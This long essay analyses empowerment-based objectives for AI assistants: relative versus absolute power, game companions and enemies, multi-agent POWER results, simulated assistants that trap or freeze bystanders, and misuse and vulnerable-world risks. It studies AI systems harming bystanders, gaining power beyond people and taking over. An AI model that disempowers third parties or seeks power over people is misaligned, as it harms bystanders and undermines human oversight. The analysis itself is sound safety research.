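Because a relative score subtracts the other party's power from the user's, it rises by one bit whether the user gains a bit or the other party loses one. It therefore rewards weakening others whenever that is easier. It can also leave out gains that people share. In the example, the research gives both people 3 extra bits, and the score that compares them stays the same. An absolute score includes those gains, but it doesn't reflect the user's drop from having a quarter as many options as the AI to having one thirty-second as many.

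Subtracting the AI's power from the user's also assumes that their bits measure the same kind of influence. A computer that can write any data to a gigabyte of memory has about eight billion bits of influence over that memory, but hardly any of this matters to a person in the same room. A designer would have to measure both parties' influence over the same outcomes and planning horizon. Absolute empowerment avoids this problem because it measures only the user's power.

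### Companions and adversaries

Game researchers have built characters that work with either sign. In Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, the aim was a computer-controlled companion that could help a player in games whose rules it had not met before. They gave it no goals specific to any game, only a weighted sum of three empowerments:

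$$0.5\,E_{\text{player}} + 0.2\,E_{\text{companion}} + 0.3\,E_{\text{companion} \to \text{player}}$$

The player's empowerment has the largest weight. The companion's own empowerment is included because the companion can't help if it dies. The last term, "transfer empowerment", measures how much the companion's actions can affect what the player perceives, and it keeps the companion close enough to be useful. Before each move, the companion predicts how the enemies would respond to each of its possible actions and what the player might do next, then chooses the action with the highest expected score.

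Guckelsberger and colleagues tested the companion in a simple dungeon game where characters take turns to move or shoot. In one scenario, an enemy faces the player, ready to fire. If the player dies, she has no options and her empowerment drops to zero. Her empowerment is highest if the companion shoots the enemy at close range or steps between the two and takes the bullet. It is lower if the companion ends up facing the player, because then the companion could shoot her too. The evidence is qualitative, since the researchers designed scenes to test particular duties, such as protecting the player, and described what the companion did. They also found the three weights by experiment, though the same weights worked in every scene.

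All the weights are positive, so this is an absolute objective, and it rewards the AI for its own power. In the four-action example, the first two weights give the research 5.9 points and teaching 4.2, and part of that lead comes from the AI's own gain. The transfer term rewards the AI for being able to affect what the person perceives, whereas Salge and Polani wanted to keep open the channel from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. Rewarding influence over a person's perceptions makes sense for a companion in a dungeon, but looks much less attractive for an assistant that talks to people all day.

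Two years later, *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) used the same framework with a minus sign in front of the player's empowerment. The character now raised its own power and lowered the player's, to make it a convincing enemy. The paper kept the transfer term because an enemy also has to stay close enough to affect the player. Both versions assume, as the 2018 paper makes explicit, that a player usually gains options and influence as she gets closer to her goal.

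The enemy's objective has the same form as relative empowerment. An AI that maximises E_U − E_B puts the user in the enemy's place and the bystander in the player's. Even without being given a hostile motive, it will try to weaken the bystander whenever that is easier than helping the user.

### Power to and power over

Philosophers have long distinguished two meanings of "power", and the distinction helps explain why the two kinds of objective behave so differently. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines "power to" as the capacity to do a broad range of things and "power over" as the ability to get another person to do what she otherwise wouldn't. Having power over someone need not be bad for that person. A basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, but with their consent and for the sake of their careers, so nobody would say that the coach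 disempowers them. Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power over someone.

One party can gain "power to" do things without anyone else losing it, whereas "power over" others always has a loser, because it involves dominating someone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients who recover. Bales uses this distinction to expose a gap in a common argument that humans will lose power to AI. Its premises are that AI systems will gain power and that power gained by one party is lost by another. But the first premise is about "power to" and the second is about "power over", so the conclusion doesn't follow without further premises.

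Bales goes on to describe ways an AI's gain in power can leave people worse off. An AI can increase its power to do things by taking resources that people need, or by using up the easily reached supply of something scarce. It can also use its new power to control people or to make the world harder for them to live in. The harm in these cases comes from how the AI got the power or what it did with it, rather than from the gain itself.

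Absolute empowerment is a measure of "power to", but relative empowerment isn't a measure of "power over", because a difference in bits doesn't show that anyone controls anyone. A woman with 10 bits and a man with 4 may live on different continents and never affect each other. A person can even gain power over someone else by giving up options, which reduces her power as measured by a count of options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly tears off her steering wheel, she can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve if he wants to live.

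People seem to judge who has more power by both options and results. In *Reverse-Engineering an Intuitive Psychology of Power*, Okoroafor, Saxe and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which people judged which of two players had more power across 30 economic games. They tested three relative measures: the difference between the players in expected resources, in control over each other's resources, and in the number of options each could choose from. Expected resources and number of options together predicted people's judgements best. That combination did not include control over the other player's resources, the measure closest to "power over".

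This is a reason to doubt that counting options captures everything people mean by power, because what a player could expect to receive also mattered. It doesn't support giving an AI a relative objective, because people were asked who had more power, which is already a comparison. Someone can make that comparison accurately without wanting an AI to widen the differences.

### When one player's gain is another's loss

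In some situations the absolute and relative forms come to the same thing. midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, worked out when this happens for one precise definition of power. The names are the forum handles of Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner. Their measure, written in capitals, isn't in bits. It asks how well a player could do, on average over the goals she might have, if everybody else carried on with their present strategies:

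$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(t_i, a_i, a_{-i})\big]\Big]$$

Here t_i is player i's goal, drawn at random at the start, a_i is her action, and r_i is her reward. The other players' actions, a_{−i}, follow from their strategies σ. Turner later argued in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that the single-player version of this measure is a better guide than channel capacity to how an agent's present actions affect its future choices.

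The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so that one can gain only what another loses. In such a game,

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i(\sigma) \ \geq\ c$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing her own strategy alone.

A coin game shows why the total can exceed c. Anna and Ben each lay down a coin. Anna gets a point if the coins match, and Ben gets it if they don't, so c is 1. Suppose both always play heads. Anna wins every time, so her POWER is 1. Ben could win every time by switching to tails, so his is also 1, and the total is 2. The total exceeds c because it counts Ben's mistake twice, once in Anna's POWER because she benefits from it, and once in Ben's because he could correct it. If Anna instead chooses at random, Ben can win only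 half the time whatever he does, so his POWER falls to 0.5. Hers is still 1, because Ben always plays heads and she could beat him every time. If Ben chooses at random too, each has 0.5, and the total is 1.

The proof follows the same reasoning. A player's best action earns her at least as much as whatever she actually does, and the players' actual earnings add up to c. Stavrianos and Turner conclude more broadly that power grows scarcer as agents become more capable, because capable agents make fewer mistakes that others can exploit. One commenter found this obvious. Turner replied that he had first expected total power to be constant however people played, and was surprised to find it wasn't.

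The discussion under the post then turned to whether to measure power in absolute or relative terms. Daniel Kokotajlo disliked a measure on which the players' total power is greatest when everyone plays badly, and suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner thought it misleading to force a varying quantity to be constant. The coin game partly supports both views. When Anna starts choosing at random, her own POWER doesn't change, but her share rises from a half to two-thirds, which reflects the advantage she has gained over Ben. When both play at random, their shares return to a half each, the same as when both always played heads, so the shares don't reflect the fact that neither player can exploit the other any longer.

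In a two-player constant-sum game at equilibrium, one player's POWER is c minus the other's. Anything that raises the user's POWER from one equilibrium to another therefore lowers the bystander's by the same amount, so an AI would make the same choice whether it maximised the user's POWER or the difference between the two. The two objectives can lead to different choices only where people can gain or lose together. Stavrianos and Turner proved nothing about those cases. They strongly suspected that when all players want the same thing, their total POWER is as high as it can be, and they hoped to find a rule for the cases in between. When a commenter asked whether power is also scarce in games that aren't constant-sum, Stavrianos called it a conjecture. The commenter pointed out that in real life, unlike in a game with a fixed list of moves, somebody can have an idea that opens up options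 nobody had before.

### The case for raising everyone's power

When the user can gain power without taking it from others, an AI that maximizes her share of power may give up a large gain for a small advantage. The AI in the four-action example does this when it blocks the bystander instead of doing the research. That might seem worthwhile to a user who cares only about staying ahead, but only while other people don't have AIs too.

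Suppose the bystander also has an AI assistant, and each AI can either teach its own user, which adds 2 bits to that user's power, or block the other person, which removes 3 bits from theirs. If each AI maximises the difference between its user's power and the other person's, both will block, because blocking improves the difference by 3 bits and teaching by only 2, whatever the other AI does. Both people drop from 4 bits to 1, and the difference between them stays at zero. If each AI had maximised its own user's absolute power, the difference would also be zero, but both people would have 6 bits, which is 64 options instead of 2.

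In real conflicts, fighting adds further losses. Bales makes a related point about whether an AI would use force to get human labour. Between nations, war is expensive even for the winner, and trade is often a cheaper way to get what the other side produces. Trade may also make an attack less likely, since fighting would disrupt it. An AI that attacks people can expect them to retaliate, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Bales doesn't conclude that trade would always be the better choice, and notes that some critics think economic institutions can themselves be ways of wielding power over others. Still, even a self-interested party has a reason to prefer joint gains, and an AI that is supposed to be helping has a stronger one.

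Two forum posts go further and propose more options for everyone as a general ethical aim. Both set an absolute aim and then limit it, though neither uses the words "absolute" and "relative". *Optionality approach to ethics*, by Ryo, proposes maximising the number of meaningfully different choices open to people and other beings, while screening out options that reduce the choices of others. Its example of an option nobody should be offered is a one-dollar kit for building nuclear weapons in the garden. Ryo reports having ideas for calculating all this but "not full clarity yet".

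A related post, *Cooperation is optimal, with weaker agents too*, adds a limit on relative power. It aims for "pareto-optionality", which means more options for as many and as varied agents as possible, and proposes an alliance that stops any member from becoming powerful enough to dominate the rest. It argues that even a very strong AI should join, because the AI may one day meet something stronger and would then want strong agents to be in the habit of treating weaker ones well.

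A commenter replied with a fable in which a lion tells the gazelles that cooperation is best for everyone, because if they hand over their least popular member, nobody has to waste energy on a chase. The gazelles agree, the lions multiply, the gazelles die out, and most of the lions then starve. The post's author answered that gazelles could refuse such a deal and insist on a better one. But whether they can refuse depends on how strong they are compared with the lion, which was the commenter's point. Another commenter asked what would enforce a contract between agents of wildly different power. The author's answer was an alliance of stronger agents, which seems a weak guarantee because nobody has yet observed one.

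The fable gives a reason to monitor relative empowerment, though not to maximise it. People may need enough bargaining strength to keep their share of joint gains. A user who has 7 bits only because an AI with 12 allows it is in a different position from one who could defend her 7 bits, but measuring only the options each has now would not show the difference.

### How large a gap is acceptable

The research in the four-action example is based on a behaviour that Heitzig and Potham expect from their objective, under the heading "inadvertent power seeking". Their robot tries to increase what people can achieve, and research is a good way to do it. The robot shares its findings, but some may be intelligible only to the robot, so only it can use them. The robot then gains more power than the people it works for, without having aimed at power for itself. Heitzig and Potham offer this as a hypothesis,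 without a formal analysis or an experiment.

Their objective includes inequality aversion, but only between people. The robot's own power is not in the formula, so its score stays the same however much more power it gains than people have. They list a growing gap between individuals and AI systems among the possible effects of their approach, but are unsure whether it is a problem. They argue that the robot would seek power only when doing so increased human power overall, so its power-seeking may be harmless if people gain as well.

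The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, which Bales discusses, gives one reason to disagree. On this account, being able to control someone illegitimately already counts as domination, even if the ability is never used. Bales thinks that sufficiently capable and widespread AI systems would plausibly have that ability. If so, people could lose something as the gap in power between them and AI systems widened, even if each person could do more every year. Bales also imagines a future in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and flourishes there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People would have at least as much power to live good lives as they do now, but no say in most of what happened. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and leaves open whether it amounts to disempowerment. By an absolute measure, nothing would be wrong with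 this future unless the list of things people might want to achieve included a say in the rest of the galaxy.

The other reason is that the AI might not stay helpful. Heitzig and Potham's robot estimates what people can achieve by assuming that it will keep following its own policy, so the estimate depends on its continued good behaviour. If that assumption fails, the robot could do more harm the larger its power advantage over people. Bales argues, however, that an AI indifferent to people has most reason to seek control of them at middling levels of capability, because a weak AI can't take control and a very strong one has little to gain from their labour or to fear from their resistance. But a very strong AI with unlimited goals might still take the resources people live on, so a wide gap in power offers them little protection.

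Heitzig and Potham suggest a change that could address this without subtracting anything. They would make the AI plan as though it had a small chance of becoming an agent that acts at random, or even one that tries to minimise human power. They propose this to make people less dependent on the AI and to protect them if it fails. It would probably also make the robot more cautious about research that only it can use, because the harmful agent it might become would have those findings. The change wouldn't reward the AI for switching itself off merely to close the gap, since its power would count against it only to the extent that it might be used against people. The robot's caution would depend on the probability the designer chose, and on whether its model of the world realistically represented what it could do as such an agent.

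## When helping one person takes power from another

An AI that maximises one person's absolute empowerment gains nothing by weakening other people, but it also loses nothing if it weakens them by accident. Suppose a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms so that her calendar stays flexible. Her colleagues find it harder to arrange their own work, although neither she nor the assistant wants to get in their way. (A manager who wanted to obstruct them would pose a different problem.)

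The example comes from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which studies this side effect in simulation. The first version, *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), warned that objectives that seem aligned when an AI serves one person can become misaligned when several people are present. The current version has a theorem, 400 generated test layouts and a comparison with goal inference, in which empowerment does better than the original title suggests.

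### Measuring the bystander's loss

The researchers call the harm bystander disempowerment and define it as a difference:

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over an episode, with later moments counting for less. The reference assistant acts at random in the same environment with the same two people. If D_B is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. For example, if the bystander has half a bit less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the reference assistant at each of ten moments, the loss is 5 bits before discounting.

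Earlier measures of side effects are mostly based on which states of the world remain reachable, so they can miss a loss of influence. For example, an assistant might control the heating in a shared office for one worker and override whatever her colleague sets. The room still passes through the same range of temperatures every day, so every temperature remains reachable. But the colleague's settings no longer affect the temperature, so his empowerment over the heating is zero.

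The choice of reference matters because an assistant that acts at random still affects the people around it. It moves things, and sometimes frees or traps a person by chance. If it would occasionally have let a bystander out, a trained assistant that ignores him can count as disempowering him. A trained assistant can also do real damage and still score zero if the random one would have done as much. Someone deciding whether to allow such a machine into a building would probably want to compare it with having no machine there.

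The theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, counting both immediate and later effects. Let δ be the least that one such action costs the bystander, η the extra amount of them that the trained assistant takes compared with the reference, and ε the most he gains from everything else it does. If

$$\eta\,\delta > \epsilon$$

then the bystander ends up with less power than under the reference. Five extra trade-off actions that each cost him at least 0.4 bits take away at least 2 bits. If the assistant's other actions give back at most 1.5, he has a net loss.

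This is close to an accounting result. The inequality doesn't include the size of the user's gain, so it would also apply to an assistant that harmed the bystander without helping the user. It also doesn't show when an assistant will choose such actions often. The researchers suggest that one likely setting is a bottleneck the assistant can control, but only experiments can show how common the problem is.

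### Boxes on a five-by-five grid

They built Disempower-Grid, a family of small simulated worlds, for those experiments. Each of the 400 generated layouts is a grid of 25 squares containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal square, then get a new goal elsewhere. Neither person's points depend on the other's, so the rules don't put them in competition.

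The assistant comes in four versions. Two have bodies and must walk up to a box to move it. One of these can push and pull, while the other can only push, so a box it pushes against a wall may stay there permanently. A third version has no body and can move any box on the grid by one square. The fourth can do that and also freeze the bystander for four steps.

The researchers trained one set of assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer her goal and help her reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power:

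| Assistant | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| The two versions with a body | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| No body, moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| No body, moves any box, can freeze | 27% | 96% |

The abstract reports disempowerment in 27–96% of layouts, but the 96% is for goal inference. Empowerment had a lower rate than goal inference in all four conditions. In the conditions with a body, the gaps between the two are only 5 or 6 percentage points, which could be chance even if each figure is based on all 400 layouts. The gaps without a body are 27 and 69 points, which is far too large to be chance.

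The individual percentages are harder to interpret. A layout counted if the measured loss was above zero, however small. If a trained assistant made no difference to bystanders, measurement error alone could produce a loss in about half the layouts. So rates of 43% and 56% don't by themselves establish that an empowering assistant was worse for bystanders, on average, than one acting at random, and they don't measure how much power anyone lost. The comparison between the two objectives is better evidence because both were tested on the same layouts.

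The difference may arise because an assistant helping the user reach a particular destination needs to clear only one route and can leave the boxes anywhere else. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment does better when the whole area around her is open, and a bystander can use that space too. This would also fit the finding that being able to move any box from anywhere was associated with less harm under the empowerment objective, but not under goal inference.

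### How bystanders lost power

The researchers identify four ways the assistant took power from the bystander. It could block his goal with a box, move boxes until he had only a narrow way through, leave him trapped while it cleared a path for the user, or, in the version that allowed it, freeze him.

The assistant may harm the bystander for little gain. In a layout that the researchers designed by hand for the first version, the user started shut in a corner, near a hallway wide enough for one person. The assistant pushed a box to the right, which let the user out but trapped the bystander in the hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it had no reason to because its score depended only on the user's power. When the researchers removed its ability to pull, the assistant helped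 the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. Limiting what an assistant can do therefore doesn't reliably protect the people around it.

Freezing is the most direct of the four, and it is where the two objectives' results differed most. An assistant that infers the user's goal tries to get her to one particular square. The bystander might get in her way and does nothing to help her, so the assistant has little to lose by holding him still for the whole journey. An assistant that maximises her empowerment gains from a freeze only if his movements would otherwise limit where she can go in the next few steps. Freezing him doesn't change her score if he is on the far side of the grid, and it keeps the hallway blocked if he is standing there. This is probably why the empowerment objective led to less freezing.

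It did not fully prevent the bystander from losing power. In another hand-designed layout, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander and did so more often as training went on. The 27% figure also looks somewhat better than it is, because the comparison is with an assistant that picks actions at random. That assistant sometimes freezes the bystander too, which lowers the bystander's power in the comparison case.

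### Counting the bystander as well

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's power too. The researchers define joint empowerment as the sum of the two people's individual empowerments, E_U + E_B. An earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), promised extensions that would empower one person without harming another. In the later experiments, joint empowerment, one of these extensions, protected the bystander fairly well but left the user worse off.

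They tested the sum on 106 layouts in which an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. These came from a set of 110, so the harm occurred in 96% of the set, compared with 43% and 56% for the assistants with bodies in the main test. The rates differ because all 110 layouts were versions of the hallway grid, with the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and only the places of the goals and a key varied. In the four exceptions, a goal in the hallway kept the assistant from pushing the box across it. The 96% therefore applies only to this hallway, and the 106 layouts are closer to one test repeated many times than to 106 separate tests.

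Under the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48%. (An appendix to the first version counts 51 layouts with an increase and 55 without, which would swap the two percentages.) Where it rose, it ended only about 2% above its level with an assistant acting at random. But he consistently kept more empowerment than when the assistant served only the user, and he earned more points.

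The user earned significantly fewer points than she did with an assistant devoted to her. In the original hallway grid, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so she lost only part of the help. The researchers ask whether an objective that leaves the user this much worse off can count as assistance. Someone buying a personal assistant might share their doubt, while the person stuck in the hallway might think the user had been getting more than her share.

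The test also doesn't show how little the user would have to lose for the assistant to protect the bystander. The sum gives both people equal weight, so the assistant will take one bit of empowerment from the user whenever the bystander gains more than one bit as a result. In the hallway, a far smaller weight on the bystander might have been enough, because stepping aside would have helped the user just as much as pushing the box. Some of the harm occurred because the assistant was indifferent between two equally good ways of helping, and it could avoid that kind of harm without making the user worse off.

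To compute the sum, the assistant must know what each bystander can do, which the researchers consider a strong assumption when there are several bystanders. The sum is also the same whether two people have 3 bits of empowerment each or one has 6 and the other has none, so with larger groups the designer has to decide how to weigh people's power.

The first version credits joint empowerment to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), but that work used the name for a different quantity. Its joint empowerment treats everyone's actions as the input to a single channel and measures their combined influence on the next state. The two quantities differ when, for example, two people each have a switch for the same stairway light. Each person either flips their switch or leaves it alone,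 and the light changes if exactly one of them flips. If one person flips at random, the other's choice carries no information about whether the light ends up on, so each has zero bits of empowerment and the sum is zero. Together they control the light completely, so their combined empowerment is 1 bit.

Combined influence suits teams, and van der Heiden and colleagues used it to train agents that shared one reward. The empowerment term encouraged the agents to respond to one another instead of relying on a partner's habits. Agents trained with such a term learned faster and succeeded more often in three cooperative tasks. These results don't show that the measure would protect a bystander with separate aims, and combined influence can be high even when one person has all of it.

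### From the grid to shared assistants

The grid results depend heavily on how the program estimates power. The program looks three steps ahead, varies only the first action of the person it is measuring, and lets everyone else, including the assistant, move at random. Three steps is enough to reach every square except the four corners from the centre of an open five-by-five grid. In a larger building, the same estimate would miss a blocked corridor a minute's walk away.

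The estimate also differs from the definition because it assumes the assistant moves at random, while the definition uses the assistant's actual behaviour. The estimate captures the effect of a box left across a doorway, but the assumption of random movement would make it miss an assistant that waits to block the bystander whichever way he turns. The experiments therefore mostly measure how an assistant rearranges the world, and less how it treats people from moment to moment.

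The simulated people also never adapt to what the assistant does. A real bystander could complain, move the box himself or ask the user to call the assistant off, and might recover much of what he had lost. He might also learn to avoid places where the assistant works, which would make his loss larger and harder to notice. The researchers deliberately kept the people's behaviour fixed to see whether disempowerment arises in the simplest case, and left adaptation to later work.

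There is evidence from less artificial settings that assistants built for one person affect others, although it covers a wider range of harms. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants based on language models. It finds 118 distinct cases of risk, 94 of them backed by the studies' own evidence. Most of the other people involved interacted with the assistant directly, as co-workers sharing it or recipients of its messages. About a fifth were closer to the bystander on the grid, because they never operated the assistant but it overheard them, held information about them or exposed them to its actions.

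Some of the cases look like losses of influence. Voice assistants mistook a nearby speaker for the user and changed the user's request. Assistants in homes and shared cars applied one person's history to someone else. In systems with shared memory, deletion and access controls did not always work consistently across users, so people could lose control over information they had contributed. Chen and colleagues classify such harms by type but do not measure empowerment. They also excluded studies that identified no risk, so their counts cannot show how often a shared assistant leaves someone worse off.

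## Why empowering untrustworthy agents is dangerous

The manager whose assistant kept reserving the good meeting rooms meant her colleagues no harm. But if she wanted one of them to fail, control of the rooms and a record of everyone's appointments would help her. An assistant that maximises her empowerment has reason to provide both, whether she wants her colleague to fail or succeed, because they add to what she can do.

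Power helps people achieve whatever goals they have, and some people have goals that involve harming others. A goal-agnostic objective gives the AI no reason to treat those people differently, so an AI that maximises it will empower them too. Cannell wants AI to empower people because nearly every long-term plan requires power, but this is also true of long-term plans to harm others.

An example from online debate about the idea is an AI that teaches people a simple way to build a nuclear weapon in their garage. Anyone who takes the lesson gains a new option, so the AI has done exactly what its designers asked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates this kind of danger, misuse, from the danger of an AI that departs from its user's intentions. Following instructions correctly can't prevent harm when the instructions are harmful. An AI that maximises empowerment might even supply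 the means before anyone asks, since its objective gives it a reason to.

Someone with no bad intentions can be trustworthy with a delivery van but untrustworthy with a pathogen, because the acceptable probability of misuse depends on how much harm the misuse could do. Suppose that some added power does good worth B if its holder uses it well and harm worth H if she misuses it. Giving it to her is a good bet only when the probability of misuse is below B/(B + H). If the possible harm equals the possible good, that limit is one half. If the harm is a thousand times larger than the good, the limit is about 0.1%, and few people could prove that their probability of misuse is that low.

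### Where intentions enter the formulas

Channel capacity doesn't account for how a person uses her options. Suppose a woman can reliably reach 16 outcomes, which gives her a capacity of 4 bits. If an AI could teach her to repair engines or to build a bomb, and each lesson added one outcome, either would raise her capacity to log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. If she could also use the bomb to threaten people, she could reach more outcomes, and the bomb lesson would score higher than engine repair. The people she threatened would lose power, but her score doesn't include their losses. If the AI were maximising her power relative to theirs, their losses would count in favour of teaching her to build the bomb.

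Effective empowerment scores people by their predicted behaviour, but this can reward an AI more for giving the bomb to a more dangerous person. Suppose that she currently picks each of her 16 outcomes equally often. Over a single choice, having the bomb adds about 0.007 bits to her score if she would use it once in a thousand choices, and about 0.087 bits if she would use it once in 17.

The victims' losses do count if the AI adds up everybody's power. In a town of 1,000 people with 4 bits of power each, an AI might have to decide whether to teach everyone to build a bomb that would kill the whole town. The lesson adds about 87 bits in total, and a single explosion would destroy all 4,087. The AI should withhold the lesson if it expects more than a 2.1% chance that somebody will use the bomb within its planning horizon, or about 1 in 46,000 for each person. If its model of human behaviour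 put the individual chance at 1 in 100,000, it would teach the lesson. So the decision depends on estimating people's motives, which a goal-agnostic objective was meant to make unnecessary.

The same dependence appears in the more elaborate objective that Heitzig and Potham propose. For a person h who has not yet reached a goal g, their robot scores her ability to attain it as

$$C_h^{g}(s) = \gamma_h\ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim s,\ \pi_h(g),\ \pi_{-h},\ \pi_r}\big[\,C_h^{g}(s')\,\big]$$

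The score is 1 once she attains the goal g. Until then, it is the average score of the situations s′ that might come next, discounted by γ_h for the delay. The next situation depends on how she would act if she wanted g, written π_h(g), the robot's policy π_r, and everyone else's behaviour π_{-h}. Other people's malice can affect her score only through π_{-h}, which the robot computes by averaging their behaviour over all the goals they might have.

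Suppose the robot's list contains 1,000 possible goals for her neighbour, and one of them would lead him to blow up the town if he could. If the robot weights the goals equally, it gives a 0.1% chance that he wants to do it. If the designer had divided the list differently, so that 50 of the 1,000 goals required an explosion, the chance would be 5%. Neither figure is based on how many people actually want to blow up towns. Even if the neighbour announced that he meant to do it, the robot would raise its estimate only if its model of behaviour already linked such threats to violence.

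The average takes some account of malice. Heitzig and Potham require the list of goals to cover every possible state of the world, so a town in ruins must satisfy at least one of them. They expect that their robot would rarely give anyone the means to harm others, because the objective gives most weight to the people with the least power, and a victim would become one of them. They present this as a hypothesis without formal analysis, and say they did not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power. Their expectation seems reasonable for an obvious weapon, but a chemistry course or a biology laboratory is a harder case, because nearly everyone who benefits from it would use it well.

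### One in a thousand, a thousand times

Even a very small chance of misuse becomes large when enough people have the option. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance per year of using some catastrophic option. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe to empower, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 9.5% among 100 people and over 99.99% among 10,000. An AI that judged each person separately would find only a 0.1% risk each time.

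This calculation assumes that people's decisions are independent. If the same things tempt everyone, the bad outcomes cluster in the same years. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody would consider using the option, while in the tenth year, perhaps during a war, each person has a 1% chance of using it. The average is still 0.1% per person per year, but the chance that somebody uses it in a given year falls from 63% to about 10%. The calculation also assumes that each person's risk is independent from year to year. If the 0.1% instead means that one person in a thousand is certain to use the option at the first opportunity and the rest never will, a group that gets through the first year is safe from then on. The truth is probably between these cases, since people's characters are fairly stable but their circumstances change.

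In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, say from a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs were that easy to make, governments could try to suppress the physics or confiscate the glass, but some people would work out the secret and others would hide materials. Bostrom thinks many cities would be destroyed even in the optimistic case.

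Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. The present order has little capacity to stop individuals before they act or to solve global problems collectively, and people's motives vary widely. A small group, which Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He suggests their motives might include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and simple curiosity.

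How easy mass destruction can safely become depends on how much damage each attempt does. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. A bomb that destroys only one city could still devastate civilisation if anyone could make it. If one person in ten million were willing to use such a bomb, a world of eight billion people would have about 800 bombers.

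Bostrom says the danger comes from the overlap between the apocalyptic residual and "the set of empowered actors". An AI that maximises everybody's power would deliberately enlarge that set. Ordinary technology spreads slowly and incompletely because it depends on somebody profiting from it or wanting to copy it. A capable AI with this objective would look for abilities that people lack and provide them.

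Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts a related claim, that technology is already making it easier for small groups to do great damage. He has not seen a data series that shows such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that extreme cases are a bad basis for general policy. Both points are fair, but a missing trend is weak evidence about an AI that could hand out an entirely new capability, because the danger would come from a jump that past data could not show.

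### When everyone means well

Empowering more people would increase the risk of harm even if none of them were malicious. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all care only about the common good. Each can take some action that would affect everyone, and each honestly estimates its value. If the action is harmful, most of them will see that and refrain. But it goes ahead if even one person wrongly judges it beneficial, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group.

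In their model, the action has a true value V and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. When V is negative, write p for the chance that a given person mistakes it for positive. With N people making independent errors, the chance that somebody acts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

This has the same form as the 63% calculation, with honest mistakes in place of bad intentions. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, then p is about 16%, so one person working alone will usually get it right. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%, and with twenty it is about 97%.

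Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Another example is the American magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Four governments are thought to have known the secret, and each had chosen to keep it.

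Harm can also build up without anyone making a mistake or taking a decisive step. Bostrom describes situations in which a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, such as burning fossil fuels. Each driver contributes almost nothing to global warming, and wanting to get to work isn't a harmful goal. An AI that gave everyone except terrorists much more energy to use could still make such a problem worse. It would not identify these recipients by testing their character, because the harm comes from their combined choices.

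### Who counts as a recipient

So far the recipients have been human. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell asks whether his AI would also empower animals, aliens, the dead or fictional beings, and answers "maybe yes", depending on how broadly it recognises agents. He expects broad definitions of an agent to hold up better in the long term. He suggests that agents are systems that maintain power over the future, meaning their actions have a high channel capacity to later states of the world. He also counts organisations and corporations as agents.

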